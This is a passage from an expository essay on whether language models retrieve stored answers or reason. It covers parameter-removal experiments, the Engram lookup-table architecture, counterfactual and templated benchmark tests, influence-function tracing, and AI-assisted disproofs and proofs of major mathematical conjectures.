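The researchers removed such directions from the feed-forward parts of three of the model's 32 layers. The model kept these shares of its original performance:

| Task | Share kept |
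|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model could still plan the solution but could no longer do the sum. It wrote the same working as the original model, including 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its recall of common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, while its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

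This is good evidence that reciting text and reasoning about information in the prompt depend on different parameters. It doesn't show that arithmetic is a form of memorization, because the method removes whatever only a few texts use, and that would include an exact procedure for adding if most texts contain no sums. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the directions they removed might contain precise and sophisticated structure. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss by 0.18.

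### Adding a real lookup table to a language model

If language models use part of their computation to imitate a lookup table, giving them a real one should help. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at the Chinese company DeepSeek in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, using a component called Engram. Their example is the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". In an earlier trace of a language model, the representation of "Wales" stood for the country in the first two layers, the title of princess by the fourth, and Diana herself only at the sixth. A table could supply the same information in one step.

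At each position, Engram looks up the last two tokens and the last three tokens. It first merges variants such as "Apple" and "apple", which shrinks the vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%. That still leaves about $10^{15}$ possible three-token phrases, far too many to store separately, so Engram uses a hash function, a fixed formula that assigns each phrase to an entry in a much smaller table. Different phrases sometimes share an entry, so Engram uses eight formulas for each phrase length and joins the results. Two phrases rarely share an entry under all eight.

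Each entry is a list of parameters learned during training. After retrieving an entry, the network compares it with its representation of the text so far and multiplies the entry by a number between 0 and 1. If the entry doesn't fit the context, the number is close to 0 and the entry has almost no effect. In examples the researchers examined, the number was high at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

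Cheng and colleagues looked for the best division between table and computation in mixture-of-experts models, which use only about a tenth of their parameters for each token. They kept the total size and the compute fixed, and moved some of the parameters that a token leaves idle from the experts to the table. The loss was lowest with 20% to 25% of these idle parameters in the table. With about 60% there, the model was roughly as good as one with no table, and beyond that it got worse, so the table could take over part of the network's work but could not replace the computation.

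They then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each on the same 262 billion tokens. One had a table with 5.7 billion parameters and correspondingly fewer experts. It did better on all 27 of the question-answering, reasoning, reading, programming and mathematics tests they report, including these:

| Test | No table | With table |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 48.8% | 50.7% |
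| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 37.8% | 40.8% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.3% | 30.7% |

After further training on long documents, the model with the table was also better than the model without it at finding several items hidden in a long text, scoring 97.0% to 84.2%.

Surprisingly, reasoning improved more than trivia. The researchers think this is because the table handles familiar phrases early on, which frees later layers for other work. Their evidence is that the fifth layer of the model with a table most resembled about the twelfth layer of the model without one.

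With the table switched off, the finished model kept only 29% to 44% of its performance on factual questions, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. On TriviaQA, that means a fall from 50.7% to about 15%, far below the 48.8% of the model that never had a table. So the table mostly took over facts that the other layers would otherwise have stored. Switching off a component that a network relies on can also do other damage, so these percentages don't measure exactly where the facts are stored.

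Large tables are practical because the text alone determines which entries the model needs, so the software can fetch them from ordinary computer memory while the first layers are running. In a test with a table of 100 billion parameters, this slowed the model by less than 3%. Google had already used a simpler table in Gemma 3n, a model released in 2025 that runs on phones. That table stores a separate entry for each token at each layer.

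### How much is table and how much is procedure

None of these experiments measures how much of an ordinary model is a lookup table. Engram's 20% to 25% is the share of spare parameters that worked best as a table in one design, and a network without a separate table may mix storage and calculation in the same layer. Even the "6 plus 9" feature is both a stored fact and a step in a procedure.

The division by task is clearer. Models recite passages and recall particular facts mostly by retrieval. They do short sums by combining many narrow rules, some of which work like lookup tables, in a procedure that covers thousands of problems. Reasoning from information in the prompt seems to depend least on stored content, because it held up well after Merullo's edit and reading comprehension held up well without Engram's table. It is therefore partly right to describe a model as a patchwork of small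 programs, but these programs share components and pass intermediate results to each other, and models use them in contexts as different as sums and journal references.

This picture comes from a small and favourable sample. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even for those prompts, they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their method takes the model's attention as given, so it can't explain why the model used one earlier token rather than another. In one of their own examples, a key step worked by redirecting attention, and the method missed it.

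The results also depend on which units researchers examine. Anthropic's team used artificial features because single neurons were too hard to interpret, but *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that the original keys and values are almost as easy to interpret as one common type of artificial feature. Nikankin and colleagues warn that they could find only the kinds of rule that people had thought to look for.

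The biggest gap is in long reasoning. Most of these traces explain a single token, but a model working on a proof may write many thousands, using what it has already written as input for the next step. Much of the procedure is therefore in the text rather than in any single pass through the network. For example, Haiku's method for 36 + 59 would work on two twenty-digit numbers only if its estimate were accurate to within five. But a model could add them correctly by writing out one column at a time and using its small table of digit sums at each step.

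## Tests that separate recall from reasoning

Nobody can yet trace how a model's internal activity produces a proof thousands of words long. But researchers can choose problems on which a model that recalls answers would perform differently from one that works them out.

One way to separate recall from reasoning is to change a problem's surface details but keep the rule for solving it. A model that knows how to solve a word problem about apples should also solve it with pears and different numbers, whereas a stored answer would be wrong. Another way is to keep the surface and change the rule, as in Cunningham's example of chess with altered rules, where habits from ordinary chess become a handicap.

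Researchers can also use problems written after the training data was collected. Cooper and colleagues took this approach when they compared famous books with books published after training. But a new exam question may closely resemble an old one, so the strictest test is to ask the model for a result that nobody has found yet. If the model succeeds, it can't have retrieved a stored answer, but failing is little evidence that it can't reason, because people have failed at the same problems.

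### Changed rules and changed numbers

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. Models had to add in base nine, work with a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero, and judge chess openings in which the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares.

Base nine has no digit 9, so the number after 8 is 10. To add 27 and 62, you add 7 and 2 to get nine, write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 is also nine, so the total is 100, not 89 as in base ten. Someone who understands column addition only has to change when to carry. A model that relies on stored digit sums, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, would get the wrong result for 36 of the 81 pairs of base-nine digits.

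The models did substantially worse under the changed rules, even when they wrote out their steps. Wu's team also asked simple questions about the new rules, such as which number follows 18 in base nine (20). GPT-4 usually got these right but still did worse on the tasks, so misunderstanding the instructions can't explain the gap. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) concludes from these results that the models often relied on narrow procedures that didn't transfer well.

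In most of the tasks, though, the models did better than chance. A table of ordinary sums would always give 89 for 27 + 62, even in base nine, so the models must have had some ability to adapt. People are also slower and less accurate in base nine, because they have had much more practice in base ten. But an adult with a pencil and enough time would get nearly every sum right, and GPT-4 didn't, even when it wrote out its steps.

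*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by researchers at Apple, turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. The researchers filled in each template in 50 ways, which changed the details of the question but not the rules for solving it. GSM8K had been public since 2021, so models could have trained on the original questions. Scores generally fell on the new versions, but those of the best models hardly changed. GPT-4o scored 95.2% on GSM8K and 94.9% on the variations.

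Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With remarks like this, accuracy fell by about 66 percentage points for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and by 17.5 for OpenAI's o1-preview.

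A bad rule explains this error better than a stored answer does, though critics took it as evidence of memorization. Nearly every number in a school word problem is needed for the answer, so a model could do well by learning to use them all. The model that answered 185 had applied that rule to a sentence it had never seen.

### How current models do

The models in both experiments are now at least two years old. Kelly and colleagues (2026), at Google, tested 18 newer models in *Humanity's First Exam*. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and the researchers built them from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly and consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

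Random slips could produce this gap without memorization. Suppose a model understands every question but has an independent 3% chance of slipping on each attempt. It would get five attempts in a row right with probability $0.97^5$, or about 86%. A model that had memorized particular questions would do far worse on variants than on repeats of the same question, but the combined figure doesn't show whether errors come from slips or memorization. Still, a system that only had answers to the original wording would score far below 86%.

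Misread pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these questions than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks show how hard a problem a model can solve but not how easy a problem it can fail. This may be one reason people disagree so strongly about whether models can reason, since some remember the hardest problem a model solved and others remember the easiest one it got wrong.

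Current models also do well on much harder problems that are not on the web. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for the benchmark and mostly kept private. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, so its score is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be. The leading models' near-perfect scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are further evidence that models can solve problems they haven't seen before.

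### Tracing answers back to training documents

Another way to separate recall from reasoning is to trace an answer to the training documents it depended on. Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* for two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 35 billion.

Retraining a model without each document in turn would be far too expensive, so they estimated the effect. Let $w$ be the model's parameters and $L(d)$ its loss on document $d$. The influence of $d$ on an answer is roughly

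$$-\nabla_w \log P(\text{answer})\cdot H^{-1}\,\nabla_w L(d)$$

where $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. The influence is positive when the parameter changes that make the document easier to predict also make the answer more probable. Without $H$, this is much like the similarity measure in Domingos's formula.

Ruis and colleagues scored documents containing 2.5 billion tokens for their influence on answers to factual questions and three simple kinds of mathematics problem, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. Each factual question depended on a mostly different set of documents, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. For mathematics, a document that helped with one problem tended to help with others of the same kind, even though the numbers were different. The most influential documents often showed the method in a formula or code, and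 usually didn't contain the answer.

For example, the slope of the line through (1, 2) and (3, 8) is (8 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 3. If a model looked up slopes, a page that mentioned these points would matter only for this problem. If it used the formula, a page explaining the formula would matter for every pair of points. Ruis and colleagues found the second pattern.

The 2.5 billion tokens were only a small part of the models' training text, so documents with the answers to the mathematics problems could have been in the rest. But the same sample contained documents with the answers to factual questions, which suggests the difference is real. The difference also fits Merullo's finding that removing the parameters used for memorized text damages recall of facts more than logical reasoning.

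These results don't refute Chollet's description of a model as a collection of small programs that the prompt retrieves. A model that learned the slope formula from web pages and applies it on request fits that description well. A harder test is whether a model can solve a problem for which no web page gives a procedure.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if the spacing is right. With a spacing of 1/5, moving five steps along a row covers a distance of one, and so does moving three steps across and four up. There are 12 such moves, so each point away from the edge has 12 partners, for a total of about $6n$ pairs. With a spacing of 1/65, there are 36 moves and about $18n$ pairs.

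Erdős chose the spacing carefully and got the number of pairs to grow slightly faster than $n$. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed $\delta>0$ the number of pairs would stay below $n^{1+\delta}$ once $n$ was large enough. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for some fixed $\delta>0$ and infinitely many $n$.

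The points of a square grid correspond to complex numbers $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers. The model replaced these with numbers from richer systems called number fields, each of which has a size called its degree, $f$. Very roughly, the construction produces $n=A^f$ points with $B^f$ partners each, where $A$ and $B$ are constants greater than one. The number of partners is then

$$B^f=\left(A^f\right)^{\log B/\log A}=n^{\log B/\log A}$$

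which is a fixed power of $n$, as the disproof requires.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the proof and traces its ingredients. The method for producing many suitable moves resembles one Ellenberg and Venkatesh used for a different purpose. The infinite supply of number fields that keeps $A$ and $B$ constant comes from work by Golod and Shafarevich in the 1960s. Letting the degree grow without limit was new. Others had thought of looking for counterexamples in number fields, but most experts believed the conjecture and so had little reason to try very hard.

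The model generated the proof in one shot, and people then used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to improve the presentation. According to OpenAI (2026), the model was general-purpose and had not been trained specifically for mathematics or given software to search through proof strategies. An abridged record of its reasoning includes the remark "Number fields deserve a closer look." The proof was more complicated than necessary. After reading it, the mathematician Will Sawin noticed that one prime number would suffice where the model had used many. He also showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014, whereas the simplified proof gives only about $6\times10^{-38}$.

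*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean version has 14,831 lines and assumes only two results, both from earlier publications.

This result is strong evidence against recall. Mathematicians writing about the problem had almost always said the conjecture was probably true, so a system that returned the closest answer in its training text would have agreed with Erdős.

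### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

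A mathematician can check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by calculating the map's Jacobian determinant and finding two inputs with the same output, which shows that the map has no inverse. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that this check is extremely quick but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find the counterexample.

Three polynomials of degree five in three variables have 168 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about $10^{80}$ maps to try, so Fable must have had some way to narrow the search. We can't tell what it was from the finished formula.

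### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the function

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots$$

extended to complex values of $s$. It states that, apart from a well-understood set, every $s$ at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly one half. This is equivalent to a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to $x$ can stray from a smooth estimate, of about $\sqrt{x}\log x$.

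Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But Claude drew on decades of earlier research to raise the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which rules out zeros with a real part above some number less than one. The proof needed no new concepts, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), although mathematicians had expected that any such proof would. The number theorist Alexander Dunn, whose own techniques appear in the proof, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

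On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. They confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

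The proof is based on an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a version of the problem with polynomials in place of whole numbers. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counting repeats. Building one with a zero repeated $m$ times at each of $N$ points therefore shows that $N$ is at most $D/m$, and more repeats give a tighter limit. Derivatives make it possible to control repeated zeros of polynomials, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative.

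*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the work to the right setting and Claude then "far outpaced" him. Alpöge and Claude imitated repeated zeros by chaining theta lifts, operations that number theorists already used. For a sum over the numbers up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, a length that Alpöge expected would astonish other mathematicians. The timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16.

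This proof is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than the unit distance result is. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that, unlike other recent AI results, the proof seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. But Alpöge admits to little mastery of some of the mathematics involved, so Claude must have supplied much of the technical argument.

It is too early to say how new the ideas are. In March 2026, Tao told Dwarkesh that proving the hypothesis would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unrelated areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The Lean check establishes that the proof is correct, but not which of these it uses. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) provides a 265-page draft guide for human readers, which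 still leaves thirteen steps unexplained. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines. The original was more than 200 times longer, so most of its length did not come from new ideas.

### Recombination and search

The training data couldn't have contained these proofs, because nobody had them, so the models can't have looked them up.

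This argument depends on evidence that a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions in the published literature. A similar mistake is very unlikely for the 2026 results, because specialists had worked on all three problems for decades and a published solution to any of them would have been famous.

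The usual objection is that a model can produce something new by combining stored ideas in many ways and keeping a combination that works. The histories of the proofs support part of this objection. Alon and colleagues traced most of the unit distance proof to earlier work, and Dunn said much the same about the quasi-Riemann proof. There was also some selection, since OpenAI found the unit distance proof while testing its model on a collection of Erdős problems, and people hear much less about the problems a model couldn't solve.

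AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, combines a language model with explicit search. The model proposes programs, software scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for more proposals. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. One of the mathematicians thought an expert could have made any one of the improvements in a few months.

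But search doesn't explain much unless something guides it. Suppose a proof uses ten known theorems in the right order, and the literature contains 10,000 that might be relevant. There are $10^{40}$ possible sequences, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about $3\times10^{23}$ years. AlphaEvolve can at least score a partial success, but there is no obvious way to score half a proof of the unit distance result. A model that finds the right combination must be able to judge which combinations are promising, including ones that appear nowhere in its training data. This judgement can't be a list of stored answers, though it might consist of thousands of rules of thumb.

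People also make discoveries by recombining ideas. Hendrik Lenstra used the same kind of infinite sequence of number fields to construct codes, and Litsyn and Tsfasman used it to pack spheres. Mathematicians count these as discoveries although the number fields were already known. Tim Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote about the unit distance proof, made a similar point, quoted in Quanta Magazine. He observed that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that nobody has credited a human with the solution, and nobody should.

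This reply shows that recombination can be real discovery, but not that people do nothing else. Somebody had to invent number fields and the zeta function before anyone could combine them with other ideas. Mathematicians have not found a new concept of comparable importance in the unit distance or quasi-Riemann proofs, though they may yet find one in the proof of the full hypothesis.

### What remains of the lookup claim

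The claim that a language model can only return stored answers is false. Cunningham's version, that a model can do only tasks that closely resemble something it trained on, is also false unless "closely resemble" is broad enough to include a disproof that surprised experts in the field.

A weaker claim remains plausible. Models may get most of their facts, methods and sense of what is promising from training, and be much less capable where training gave them little to work with. This would explain why they solve famous problems in mathematics, where reinforcement learning can use automatic checks, but still struggle with less well-defined work.

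Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) provides some evidence on whether models reason or recall. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

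These failures resemble those of someone who knows the standard methods well but is poor at judging when they are not enough. We wouldn't expect them from a lookup table. The comparison with an employee doesn't isolate reasoning, because the employee knows things about the organization that the model may not. A better test of the weaker claim would compare equally difficult tasks with and without automatic checks, and give the model and the employee the same background documents.
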